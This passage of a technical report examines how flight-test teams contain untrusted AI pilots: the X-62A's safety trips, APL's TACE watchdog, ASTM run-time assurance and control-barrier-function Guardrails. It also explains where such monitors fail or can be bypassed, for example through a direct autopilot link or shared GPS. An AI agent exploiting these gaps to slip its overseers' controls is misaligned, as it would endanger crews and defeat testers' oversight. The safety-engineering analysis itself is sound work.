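Gray told The Air Current that every one of these flight tests had been "low risk", meaning that a test point carried no more risk than flying an F-16 normally, even though the pilots were what he called "completely unproven robots".

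Flight testers rate a test's risk before the flight. According to Flying's *Flight Test Safety*, the team usually identifies each hazard, estimates how much injury or damage it could cause and how likely it is, and combines the two estimates. A review board then rates the test low, medium or high risk, according to the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP). The rating represents the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all the safety procedures in place.

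The risk rating describes the agent together with everything around it. In an invented example, a poor agent might head for a dangerous load on one test point in 10, and the trip might fail to stop it once in 10,000 of those occasions. The jet would then reach the dangerous load once in 100,000 test points. Without the trip it would do so once in 10, and no board would approve the flight. With the trip, a board could honestly give the test a low risk rating even if nobody trusted the agent.

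A test's risk rating affects how it is reviewed and who approves it. SETP associates medium and high risk with tests beyond normal operations, and these generally go to a formal meeting that can last from a few hours to several days. Other tests can often go to each reviewer separately, without a meeting. At Eglin, where the XQ-58A's agents flew, the U.S. Air Force (2020) moved approval of low-risk tests from a group commander to a squadron commander. A team that wants to fly a changed agent the next day therefore has good reason to keep its tests in the lowest risk category.

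Gray has an interest in the programme's success, but he also sat in the jet while agents flew it, which gives his confidence in the trips some weight. Still, a risk rating is a prediction by experienced people, and it is only as good as their list of hazards. The rating is most convincing for hazards the trips monitor directly, such as excessive load or angle of attack, because that estimate is based on more than 20 years of use.

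### What the first campaigns showed

The agents' first campaign on the jet took 12 flights from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to The Aviationist. The test team described its methods in "Agent has the Aircraft", a paper whose abstract appears on the Society of Flight Test Engineers' 2023 symposium page. The team went from an AI system's first control of the aircraft to simulated dogfights within a single flight, then repeated the process with other AI systems. It also found a way to update the autonomy during the campaign, which cut the usual cycle of flying, fixing and flying again to one night. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could switch between sets of algorithms aboard the jet in minutes.

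By September 2023 the ACE team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) adds that more than 30,000 of those lines changed in one four-week period, when the team also refined up to 8 million neural-network parameters per agent. A team that changes software that quickly has to rely on safety trips that don't change.

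It is not clear how fixed the trips were, because Hobbs and colleagues treat them as part of the simulation system, which did change. Calspan reports that the flight on 20 September 2022 was the first with the system's updated software. Unchanged trip logic can still behave differently if the system around it delivers data later or in another form. Flying the updated system with a human at the controls, before any agent was aboard, gave the team a chance to find such a fault.

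The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres. Kohler reports that the aircraft then attacked each other nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

Monitoring the quantities Hobbs and colleagues list would not have prevented a collision, because a jet can fly into another aircraft at a normal speed, attitude and load factor. Preventing one depended on the people flying and on how the agents behaved. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies that developed the agents, describes a problem of this kind. In early flights, pilots noticed that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. The company says precision and safety improved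 immediately. The trips offered no protection against this problem, and the pilots' fix works only if the agent behaves as it was trained to.

Kohler's report that the safety pilots never had to use their switch covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights. Kohler also doesn't say how many times the system tripped automatically. The published record is therefore consistent with the agents never coming near a limit, but also with the agents tripping the system several times an hour while the aircraft always took control before the pilots needed to use the switch.

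For each time the aircraft took control away from the autonomy, a useful record would list the limit involved, how far the value went past it, and whether the aircraft had been in real danger. The last item would separate necessary takeovers from false ones, which create their own hazards.

Twenty-one flights without an accident would be too few to show by themselves that the accident rate was low. At 95 per cent confidence, they would be compatible with a rate as high as 13 per cent per flight. Nobody believes the real rate was close to that, because the trips and the F-16 have a long history and a safety pilot was present.

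### Missile evasion and live intercepts

In a later project, Have Remy, agents had to use more of the flight envelope. Lockheed Martin and students of the Test Pilot School trained them to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents flew the X-62A on about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. Lockheed Martin made the project public in February 2026. According to The Aviationist, the company counts more than 100 test points and describes the task as manoeuvring at the limits of the jet's flight envelope.

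On each run, the agent flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or "exceeded safety parameters". The crew then took over and set up the next run or landed. Aerospace America does not distinguish runs that ended automatically from runs the crew chose to end, or report how many ended for safety reasons. The same information is missing for the dogfights.

It does show what an agent may do inside the limits. The agents often rolled the jet upside down and pulled, which is the worst case for the altitude calculation above. To turn left on another run, an agent banked right and pushed, where a fighter pilot would have banked left and pulled. The crew floated out of their seats in negative g through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive. James Wang, the flight test engineer in the front seat on one of the flights, called that flight "extremely nauseating".

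A trip system allows a strange manoeuvre as long as every value stays within its limits. This is mostly an advantage, because testers want to see what the agent does, and a trip that stopped everything unfamiliar would stop the test. But after a trip, the safety pilot has to take the controls. Hobbs and colleagues had listed the possibility that an agent could stay within its limits and still put enough physical stress on the pilot to impair the response. Their answer is for pilots to judge their own condition and end the agent's control early if they have doubts, but a sick or disoriented pilot may judge this poorly. The alternative is to tighten the limits on load factor and roll rate until they suit the crew as well as the airframe, which would also rule out some of the manoeuvres the project set out to test.

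In April 2026 the school ran two more programmes on the jet in parallel. HAVE HEAT produced the 27 intercepts of a T-38. The gap in the trips' coverage mattered again because the agent's task was to fly towards another crewed aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says that integrating the agents with the jet and testing them on the ground took three months.

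The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested added safety constraints. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a copy of the Air Force's announcement, describes them as enhanced safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from violating limits set by the user. The team put the rules and an outside developer's agent on the jet's open mission computer. Such rules let testers choose limits for a particular flight without changing the old trips.

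Such rules are useful only if they act before the trips do. Hobbs and colleagues planned this order for Have Leash. An added safety layer would correct the network's commands. If that failed, the trips would disconnect both the layer and the network, and the safety pilot would be the final backup. They also asked how much buffer the added layer would need to keep the trips from ending the test. The altitude example suggests at least 282 metres. With a trip at 1,782 metres, a rule that relied on the same 4 g pull-up from a 30-degree dive would have to act at 2,064 metres or higher to keep the jet from reaching the trip. A rule that corrects the flight path gently needs more room. Singletary and colleagues had already flown one such layer on the X-62A in September 2024, using barrier functions to correct a human pilot's commands.

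The new rules would count as aircraft-enforced only if they kept working when the agent's software failed. The rules were also being tested, so the school had as much reason to back them up with the old trips and the safety pilot as it did to back up any agent. The intercepts were part of the other programme, so they do not show how well the rules work.

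## Independent watchdogs between the autonomy and the autopilot

The X-62A had its safety trips long before an agent flew it. Many small uncrewed aircraft have nothing comparable, only a simple autopilot that keeps the aircraft steady and flies it to given waypoints. To test untrusted autonomy on such an aircraft, a team can add a watchdog, a separate monitor between the autonomy and the autopilot that can block the autonomy and substitute a safe action.

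The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has flown an independent watchdog on military ranges since 2014. The watchdog is part of TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments), a test system that also feeds the autonomy simulated aircraft and vehicles so that one real drone can fly a crowded mission over an empty range.

### How TACE takes control

With TACE aboard, the autonomy's commands pass through the watchdog before they reach the autopilot. According to *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018), the watchdog receives telemetry from the aircraft and a radio feed from the ground station about everything around the aircraft. It compares both with rules that the test director sets before the flight.

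| Rule | Example | What the watchdog needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Stay inside the test area and out of no-go zones | The aircraft's own position |
| Proximity | Keep a minimum distance from other live aircraft | Its own position and theirs |
| Platform | Do not exceed a maximum bank angle | The aircraft's own attitude |
| Link | Stay in contact with the ground station | Whether messages are still arriving |

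If the aircraft breaks a rule, the watchdog stops passing on the autonomy's commands and sends its own to put the aircraft in a safe state, typically circling a point chosen beforehand. The test director then decides whether to repeat the exercise, change it or move on. Lutz and colleagues also require the aircraft's ordinary command link to stay available so a remote pilot can fly it directly.

One of their scenarios at Edwards shows the whole sequence. Two small Lynx drones search together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one finds the vehicle, the other flies over to help and gets too close to the first. Each drone then abandons the search and flies to its own circling point, because sharing one could bring them too close again.

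The boundary rule works without radio contact because both the rule and the drone's position are on board. The proximity rule depends on the link. If the link fails while another aircraft is nearby, the watchdog has only that aircraft's last reported position, which soon becomes wrong. Treating a lost link as a violation limits the problem by sending the drone away to circle. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, also gave safety messages priority on the link, so an emergency stop waits for at most one routine message to finish.

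TACE's software can also run without the power to take over. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted help keeping drones inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace, but did not want another processor on the aircraft. The resulting system, GUARDIAN, advises an operator on the ground, so its protection depends on that person acting in time.

### The rules as a model

The watchdog's software reads its rules from a model that the team can rewrite for each test. *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) explains that the first version used a state machine from APL's work on NASA's Solar Probe. A state machine is a list of conditions the system can be in, with rules for moving between them.

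This design had two weaknesses on a test range. A state machine works out its current state from its previous state and the latest inputs, so its record may no longer match the drone's actual situation. For example, it might list a drone as back in bounds after the wind had carried it out again. The spacecraft version was also designed for one fault at a time, but a drone can leave the range and approach another aircraft at the same time.

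Lowman and Van Besien proposed a replacement called the ModelGraph, which attaches a logical test to every state. A state is active only while its test is true, and several can be active together. In their example, a drone at position $(x, y)$ flies in a rectangular range centred on the origin, with another aircraft at $(x_i, y_i)$. The two violations are

$$|x| \ge x_{\text{box}} \ \text{ or } \ |y| \ge y_{\text{box}}, \qquad (x-x_i)^2 + (y-y_i)^2 \le d^2,$$

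where $x_{\text{box}}$ and $y_{\text{box}}$ mark the edges of the range and $d$ is the minimum separation. The model switches three programs on and off: the autonomy, a path planner that flies the drone back into the range, and an obstacle-avoidance program.

| State | Active when | Next command |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Only the autonomy is on | None |
| Boundary violation | The drone is at or beyond the edge | Autonomy off, path planner on |
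| Proximity violation | The other aircraft is within $d$ | Autonomy off, obstacle avoidance on |
| Boundary remedied | The drone is inside and only the path planner is on | Path planner off |
| Proximity remedied | The other aircraft is beyond $d$ and only obstacle avoidance is on | Obstacle avoidance off |
| Loitering | All three programs are off | Autonomy on |

About once a second, the software finds the active states and ranks them by urgency. It then looks for a path to the safest state it can reach and sends the first command on that path. The ranking can change during a recovery, so a drone on its way back to the range can break off to avoid another aircraft.

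In this example the autonomy regains control automatically, without a decision by the test director, so control could switch back and forth rapidly if the autonomy heads straight for the edge again. In one simulation, the autonomy resumed only after the drone had crossed a second boundary on its way to the centre, which put some distance between the two switches. In a harsher simulation, another aircraft chased the drone, and both repeatedly left and re-entered the range because escaping the pursuer and staying in bounds required different manoeuvres.

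### Looking for gaps in the rules

Early in testing, a simulated aircraft was left adrift because none of the model's states was active. Lowman and Van Besien thought that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, could have caught the error. They proposed automatically translating each new model into logical statements, such as "at least one state is always active" and "the watchdog can reach any goal state from any other state". A program called a satisfiability solver would then search for a situation that breaks a given statement. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds for every position of the aircraft, including those nobody thought to simulate.

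The six-state example is small enough to check by hand. Each of the three programs is on or off, the drone is inside or outside the range, and the other aircraft is near or far, which gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations. No state is active in four of them. In three of those four, the autonomy runs alongside a recovery program, which should happen only if a command fails.

The fourth can follow from correct commands. If the drone leaves the range, the watchdog switches on the path planner. If another aircraft then comes close, the watchdog switches on obstacle avoidance, but nothing in the diagram switches the path planner off. When the drone is back inside the range and clear of traffic, both recovery programs are running and none of the six states fits. The ModelGraph then reports an error, but the report does not control the aircraft. In a simulation with both kinds of violation, the drone did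 return to the centre, so the running software may have switched programs more carefully than the simplified diagram suggests.

A proof of this kind covers only the model. The code that runs the model could still contain a mistake, and a boundary entered with the wrong coordinates would pass every check. In 2017 the verification was still a plan, and the ModelGraph code had to be rewritten for flight hardware. D'Amico and Young (2018), in *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, called for stricter coding and formal methods before ranges adopted such tools, though they worried that overly strict tools could delay autonomous systems.

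### Flights designed to break the rules

For APL's first flights, at the Army's Aberdeen test centre, Scheidt and colleagues wrote scenarios to provoke the watchdog by drawing a small Unicorn drone towards no-go areas and other live vehicles. They concluded that the watchdog could prevent unsafe actions, but their paper does not give a count of attempts and failures.

The Air Force's Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force flew TACE on a hand-launched Lynx at Edwards from 26 to 28 February 2019. Thuloweit (2019) reports in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* that TACE turned the drone back to its safe area as it approached a virtual border, and that the drone tracked a simulated ground vehicle without human commands. The "first" in the title probably refers to that unit, because Lutz and colleagues had reported ten Lynx scenarios at Edwards the year before.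 Thuloweit does not give the number of flights or takeovers.

On 25 July 2019 the same unit flew TACE on a jet about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long and capable of about 250 knots. An earlier test that year had used an aircraft flying at 30 knots. Chief engineer Jeff Jessen said the goal was to verify the safety net (Casem, *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*). The plan was to let the aircraft fly itself out of bounds and then have TACE take it to a safe point.

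The extra speed makes the watchdog's task much harder. An aircraft that heads straight for a boundary at speed $V$ keeps going for a delay $t$ and then needs one turn radius to stop getting closer. At bank angle $\phi$, the distance it uses is about

$$Vt + \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}.$$

With a one-second delay and a 45-degree bank, an aircraft needs 40 metres to turn away from a boundary at 30 knots and about 1,800 metres at 250 knots. A margin that suits the Lynx would therefore be far too small for the jet at full speed. Casem's account of the July flight describes the test's purpose and method, but not how many times TACE took over or how far the jet went past its boundary, so it is weak evidence that the margins were right.

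The Eglin test has the clearest design. In *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, King reports that human operators launched an Osprey MK III drone and switched control to autonomy that the team had programmed to leave the permitted airspace. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disengaged the autonomy and sent the drone to a safe point. The first flight was on 20 July 2023, and the team made five flights over three days, totalling 2.7 hours. The image number on Bishopp's official photograph confirms the year.

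The drone's autonomy tried to leave the airspace, as its programmers intended, and separate software stopped it. The flights are therefore evidence about the watchdog and give no reason to trust the autonomy's judgement. Sandboxx's press account, *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, wrongly credits the drone's AI with making "the right decision".

### Why provoking the watchdog is better evidence

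Suppose a team is 90 per cent sure that its watchdog works, and the drone then makes 100 flights without approaching a limit. The team should still be 90 per cent sure, because the flights would have gone the same way if the watchdog had a broken wire. Programming the drone to cross a limit once would expose a broken wire. The 100 flights show that the watchdog rarely interrupts a test for no reason.

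Deliberately provoking a violation in flight also tests more than giving the watchdog false readings on the ground. The watchdog has to receive a real position, cut off a program that is still sending commands, and get the autopilot to turn a moving aircraft in time. If the team sets the boundary well inside the real edge of the range, a failure does little harm.

The number of provocations still matters, and King does not give it. If there was one per flight, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To bring that figure below 5 per cent, the team would need 59 successes in a row. Repeating the same gentle approach 59 times would also provide little evidence about a fast approach at a shallow angle, so the team should vary speed and direction as it adds runs.

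The Eglin test also gave the watchdog an unusually simple problem. The autonomy flew towards a known line, presumably on a computer that was working normally. A real fault might flood the watchdog with messages, freeze the data it receives or put the aircraft into a spin. The test bed is meant for unfamiliar software from outside companies, but the Osprey did not carry any until a later series of navigation tests, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Before relying on the watchdog with such software, a team would want to test it with crashes and corrupted commands as well as bad routes.

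### Monitor, switch and backup

Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* presents TACE as a form of run-time assurance. In most such systems, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller, and a switch hands control to a trusted backup when the monitor detects danger. TACE's rule model is the monitor, its gate to the autopilot is the switch, and its path planner and obstacle-avoidance program are backups.

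The standards organisation ASTM sets out this pattern in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The first edition appeared in 2017, and ASTM lists this 2021 edition as active. The standard is meant mainly for certifying uncrewed aircraft, but the same questions arise in a flight test. ASTM calls the untrusted part the complex function. In one of its examples, automatic ground collision avoidance, the complex function is a human pilot.

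The standard separates two lines that descriptions of TACE tend to blur. The outer line, the predefined bounds, marks the limits of safety. The inner line, the trigger threshold, is where the monitor must act. A flight can then go in one of four ways:

- The aircraft never reaches the threshold, and the complex function stays in control.
- The aircraft crosses the threshold, and the backup brings it back and returns control.
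- The backup keeps the aircraft between the two lines but cannot return control.
- The aircraft crosses the outer line, which counts as a failure of the whole system.

In the TACE tests, King describes a takeover just before the aircraft reaches the boundary, while Casem describes one after the aircraft has crossed it. As with the X-62A's trips, both can be safe if the boundary is a trigger point with enough room beyond it. If the boundary is the real edge of the range, only the earlier takeover is acceptable.

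ASTM also requires designers to assure the monitor, switch and backup to the level that a safety assessment demands. Among the more specific requirements are these:

- Only the monitor may operate the switch, and exactly one source may supply commands at any time.
- The backup must be ready when the monitor selects it, and may use only data that the system has checked.
- Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.
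- Changing from one source to another must not upset the aircraft.
- The system must detect and handle failures in its own safety parts.

An additional component, the input manager, checks the data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 500 degrees, and looks for readings that contradict each other. If GPS showed a drone jumping 300 metres in a second while its airspeed stayed at 30 knots, a good input manager would flag the position before the monitor used it.

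Designers must also work out where the protection applies. With $D_{M_j}$ for the conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble and $D_{RF_i}$ for those in which backup $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

The system's coverage includes only conditions in which it can both detect a problem and recover from it. A drone that flies at 30 knots cannot return to the range against a 35-knot wind, however promptly its watchdog detects the boundary. Those conditions are outside the coverage, so the standard forbids relying on the system in them.

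ASTM recommends that designs have an acceptable rate of false alarms and avoid frequent switching, which was the problem in the simulated chase. It also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to excuse a poor complex function. Run-time assurance lets developers change the complex function after certification with less rework, which suits teams that retrain their agents often.

### What the protection depends on

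TACE is independent of the autonomy, so testers have more reason to rely on it than on an agent's self-check. But a team has to add it to the aircraft, and it lacks the decades of use behind the X-62A's safety trips. How much protection it gives depends on how it is installed.

The watchdog can block only the commands that pass through it. If the autonomy's computer also has a direct connection to the autopilot, perhaps left over from bench testing, a faulty agent can bypass the watchdog. The team also needs to know what happens if the watchdog fails. If it stops sending output, the autopilot needs a safe default, such as circling. If it fails but still passes commands through, the autopilot receives them unchecked.

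At Edwards, the team put the autonomy and the watchdog on separate Raspberry Pi computers so that a malfunction in the autonomy could not disturb the watchdog. This separated their software and memory, but if both computers drew on the same power supply, a short circuit in the autonomy's computer could still shut down both.

Sensors are harder to separate. The watchdog takes its position from the aircraft's telemetry, and Thuloweit describes TACE passing the aircraft's position, speed and orientation on to the autonomy, so a GPS error could mislead both the watchdog and the autonomy. A second GPS receiver connected only to the watchdog would help, unless the same interference affected both receivers.

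TACE poses a risk that a simpler watchdog would not, because it can deliberately give the autonomy false information, for example to simulate the loss of GPS. The team has to keep that information out of the safety checks, or the watchdog will monitor the simulated aircraft instead of the real one.

Even a perfect watchdog acts through the autopilot. If the autopilot fails, or cannot stop the aircraft from tumbling, a command to fly to a safe point achieves nothing. The remote pilot's link may not help either if it relies on the same autopilot. D'Amico and Young describe the onboard hardware as "soft" test termination, which leaves the aircraft flying. Where a runaway drone could reach people, the range still needs a separate way to bring it down.

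## Limiting and correcting the autonomy's commands

The X-62A's safety trips and APL's watchdog both take control away from the autonomy, which ends or interrupts the test point. A team can also leave the autonomy flying and change its commands. The simplest way is to clip each command to a fixed range. A more ambitious method calculates which commands will keep the aircraft safe and moves the autonomy's command towards them.

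### What a command limiter misses

A command limiter applies the same formula to each command separately:

$$u_{\text{out}} = \min\big(\max(u_{\text{req}},\,u_{\min}),\,u_{\max}\big),$$

where $u_{\text{req}}$ is the agent's request and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the bounds. The formula needs no model of the aircraft and no sensor readings.

Clipping works well for a quantity that closely follows its command. In the flight model that Singletary and colleagues use, load factor moves towards the commanded value and never past it, so limiting the command also limits the load factor. Clipping works less well for altitude and bank angle, which build up from many commands over time.

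Suppose an agent rolls the aircraft upside down and commands 4 g. Its roll rate and load factor are both within bounds. But the lift now points at the ground and gravity adds another 1 g, so the aircraft accelerates downwards at about 5 g, or 49 metres per second squared. Starting from level flight, in three seconds it loses about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 49\times 3^2 \approx 220 \text{ metres}.$$

At 200 metres per second, accounting for the curve of the flight path reduces this to about 210 metres. By then the aircraft is in a 41-degree dive. If a pilot takes over at that moment, needs two seconds to roll upright and then pulls 4 g, the aircraft loses roughly another 600 metres of altitude before it recovers. If the wings had been level, the agent's 4 g command would have made the aircraft climb.

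Tighter bounds on load factor cannot rule out every dangerous command. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank needs 2 g, so a limiter that permits the turn must permit 2 g. If the aircraft is upside down, the same 2 g command accelerates it downwards at 3 g, because gravity adds to the lift.

A limiter also checks each command separately, so it cannot detect a growing oscillation. An agent might try to level the wings from a 10-degree bank but, perhaps because its data arrive late, make each swing 50% larger than the last. The bank would reach 15 degrees on the other side, then 23, 34, 51, 76 and 114 degrees on alternating sides, taking the aircraft past vertical on the sixth reversal. If the limiter allows 60 degrees per second, all of this can happen without it clipping a command. Lowering the limit would make the swings slower but not smaller.

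Bowers and Thomas found both gaps in the XQ-58A's limiters. To close them, a safeguard has to monitor what the aircraft is doing as well as what the agent is commanding.

### How a control barrier function works

An aircraft can be within a safety limit but unable to stay there. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) give the example of a wingman at exactly the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to stop. A control barrier function deals with this by restricting how quickly a safety margin may shrink.

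Let $x$ be the aircraft's state, which includes its position, speed and attitude, and let $h(x)$ be its margin to a limit. The safe set is every state with $h(x)\ge 0$. The safeguard then allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + a\,h \ge 0,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. If the aircraft starts in the safe set and the condition always holds, the margin after time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-at}$. It can keep shrinking, but it never falls below zero.

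For an altitude floor, $h$ is the height above the floor and $dh/dt$ is the rate of climb. The condition therefore says that the sink rate may not exceed $a$ times the height. With $a = 0.2$ per second, the allowed rates are:

| Height above the floor | Highest allowed sink rate |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 100 m/s |
| 250 m | 50 m/s |
| 100 m | 20 m/s |
| 20 m | 4 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s |

An aircraft that always descends as fast as the rule permits takes eight seconds to go from 500 metres to 100, and nearly twelve more to reach 10 metres. The rule also allows it to fly level at 20 metres indefinitely. An altitude trip set for a steep dive would disconnect the agent long before the aircraft got that low.

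When a request breaks the condition, the safeguard sends the permitted command nearest to it:

$$u = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) + a\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

Correcting a command would be easy if the agent could command sink rate directly. At 100 metres, a request to sink at 60 metres per second would be reduced to 20, and a request for 15 would pass unchanged. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) adds weights to the distance between the requested and corrected commands, because commands such as roll rate and forward acceleration have different units.

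### From sink rate to load factor

The agents on the XQ-58A command load factor, which changes the sink rate only over time. The condition above therefore puts no direct restriction on their commands. One remedy is to treat the unused sink rate as a margin of its own. With $s$ for the sink rate, this new margin is $ah - s$. Applying the same rule to it gives the lowest upward acceleration $A$ that the safeguard may accept:

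$$A \ge 2as - a^2h.$$

For example, an aircraft might be flying at 200 metres per second with its wings level, 500 metres above the floor. If it is sinking at 40 metres per second, $A$ may be as low as −4 metres per second squared, so the agent may steepen the descent a little. In the flight model from the altitude-trip example, this allows any load factor above about 0.6 g. If the aircraft is sinking at 80 metres per second, it needs an upward acceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared, which takes about 2.3 g. A request for 1 g is then raised to 2.3 g, while a request for 3 g passes unchanged.

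If the same aircraft is upside down, positive lift pushes it toward the ground, so the formula gives about −2.3 g. If the limits forbid that, no permitted load factor satisfies the condition. The aircraft should roll upright and then pull, but a safeguard that corrects only load factor cannot command the roll.

Molnar and colleagues stress that the barrier must be carefully constructed to use speed, pitch and roll together. They suggest backstepping, which builds the barrier through the layers of the aircraft's motion, from position to velocity to bank angle. They used it in simulation to keep an aircraft away from other aircraft while also keeping it behind a geofence, a virtual boundary in the airspace.

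### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is proved for a model of the aircraft and holds for the real one only if the model is close enough. The most demanding assumption is that the aircraft can carry out the correction. With $a = 0.4$ instead of 0.2, the rule would let an aircraft sink at 173 metres per second when it is 433 metres above the floor. At an airspeed of 200 metres per second, that is a 60-degree dive, and a 4 g pull-up would use 680 metres of height. An aircraft limited to 4 g would therefore drop below the floor even though its safeguard had followed the rule up to that point.

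Putting a command limiter after the barrier calculation can therefore undo the guarantee, because the limiter may clip the command meant to save the aircraft. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds if the output is clipped or if the safety condition is relaxed whenever it conflicts with the limits. They tuned their simulated controllers to keep the commands reasonable and left a formal treatment to later work.

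The measurements and the timing also have to be right. If the altimeter reads 50 metres too high, the safeguard will protect a floor 50 metres too low. If the aircraft responds half a second later than the model predicts while sinking at 100 metres per second, it loses another 50 metres.

### Guardrails

Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails, the system they flew on the X-62A, to respect the command limits from the start. It always keeps an escape manoeuvre available and works in three steps:

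1. From the aircraft's measured state, it simulates a level 180-degree turn, with the commands clipped to their limits.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin along that simulated path and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn within a set time. The result is a single number, $h_I$, which is zero or more if the escape would work.
3. It blends the requested command with the escape command, giving the escape more weight as $h_I$ shrinks.

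The blend is

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{req}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{escape}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the escape command takes over. For an illustration, let $\beta$ be 0.01 per metre, and suppose the pilot requests 0.5 g while the escape calls for 2 g. With a margin of 300 metres, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the aircraft receives about 0.6 g. At 100 metres it receives about 1.1 g, and at zero it receives the full 2 g.

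Guardrails uses blending instead of searching for the nearest permitted command, because that search would require computing how $h_I$ changes with every part of the aircraft's state, which becomes slow for a model with eight state variables. Blending is quicker, but near a limit it also alters commands that would have been harmless.

The model behind the simulated turn treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a quarter turn takes about 18 seconds. In that time, a 20-metre-per-second wind could carry the aircraft about 370 metres towards a geofence. Guardrails keeps recalculating from the measured position, which corrects for past drift, but each new calculation still omits future drift.

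Singletary and colleagues also assume for the escape turn that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. Their version therefore does not cover the inverted 4 g pull, which the agents in Have Remy often flew.

### Fourteen test points on the X-62A

The team had first tried the method on a quadrotor drone, which braked from more than 100 kilometres per hour and stopped before reaching a virtual wall. The team then tested it in five flights on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. To the team's knowledge, no one had used control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

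On each kind of test the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within limits; the measured load went over by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet (5,700 to 6,900 m) | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The jet stayed between them, with mild bouncing near the limits |
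| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned parallel to the fence and did not cross |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, about five degrees nose down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; neither limit broken |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Made repeated attempts, including a 10-minute run | Fence and floor held; the load factor slightly exceeded its limits |

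Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, though on a strict reading the small violations of the load-factor limit are failures. Guardrails enforced that limit with an ordinary clamp, but the real jet overshoots its commands in a way the simple model does not predict. The team proposes either setting a margin inside the limit or using a better model of the jet's response.

The overshoots did not put the jet in danger. According to the USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, which predates the 2022 upgrade, the jet's simulation system operated between −2.44 and +6.8 g. If those figures still applied, a half-g overshoot of the 4 g limit still left the jet more than 2 g below the system's upper limit.

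The bouncing shows a drawback of sharing control. When the pilot pushed down near the floor, Guardrails gained authority and raised the nose. As the margin grew, Guardrails gave authority back, and the pilot's push took effect again. Giving the escape command more weight near the limit would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Guardrails also began to act quite far from the floor. A team could choose a firmer setting for an agent, which doesn't need to feel in control, but that setting would need its own flight tests.

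In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the limits did not cover. This matters because a wing's maximum lift falls with the square of speed. A jet that can pull 4 g at one speed can pull only 1 g at half that speed, so it could no longer make an escape turn that requires 4 g. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

Even with pilots trying to breach the limits, fourteen successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the result, as co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this research into products.

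In all these tests, Guardrails supervised human pilots. The paper's introduction claims that it also supervises AI-based controllers, but the paper reports no flights in which an agent made the requests. This makes little difference mathematically, because the guarantee holds for almost any requests, but it could matter more in flight. A pilot can move a stick only so fast, whereas an agent might reverse its command many times a second and cause responses from the jet that the simple model leaves out.

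### The new safety system was under test too

Guardrails exchanged data with the jet through SACS, the same module that hosts agents. Edwards Air Force Base's *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* describes SACS as added to support autonomy testing. Guardrails therefore ran on the experimental side of the jet, where the trips can switch software off.

The evidence strongly suggests that the safety trips stayed active, though Singletary and colleagues don't say so outright. One aim of the load-factor test was to avoid setting off the trips, which would make no sense if they were off. Calspan describes a safety pilot and the jet's ability to disengage the simulation system as standard features of such flights. A pilot took over to end one of the geofence tests.

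Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues had also planned for the trips in Have Leash to be able to disconnect the added safety filter along with the network. They counted both the filter and the network as part of the "system under test".

They also planned to test the filter before the neural network. The early flights would use a simple scripted controller to trigger collision avoidance and the geofence, first separately and then together. This order makes a failure easier to explain, because if the filter and the agent were both unproven, either could have caused it. The Guardrails flights fit this plan, with a human pilot in place of the script.

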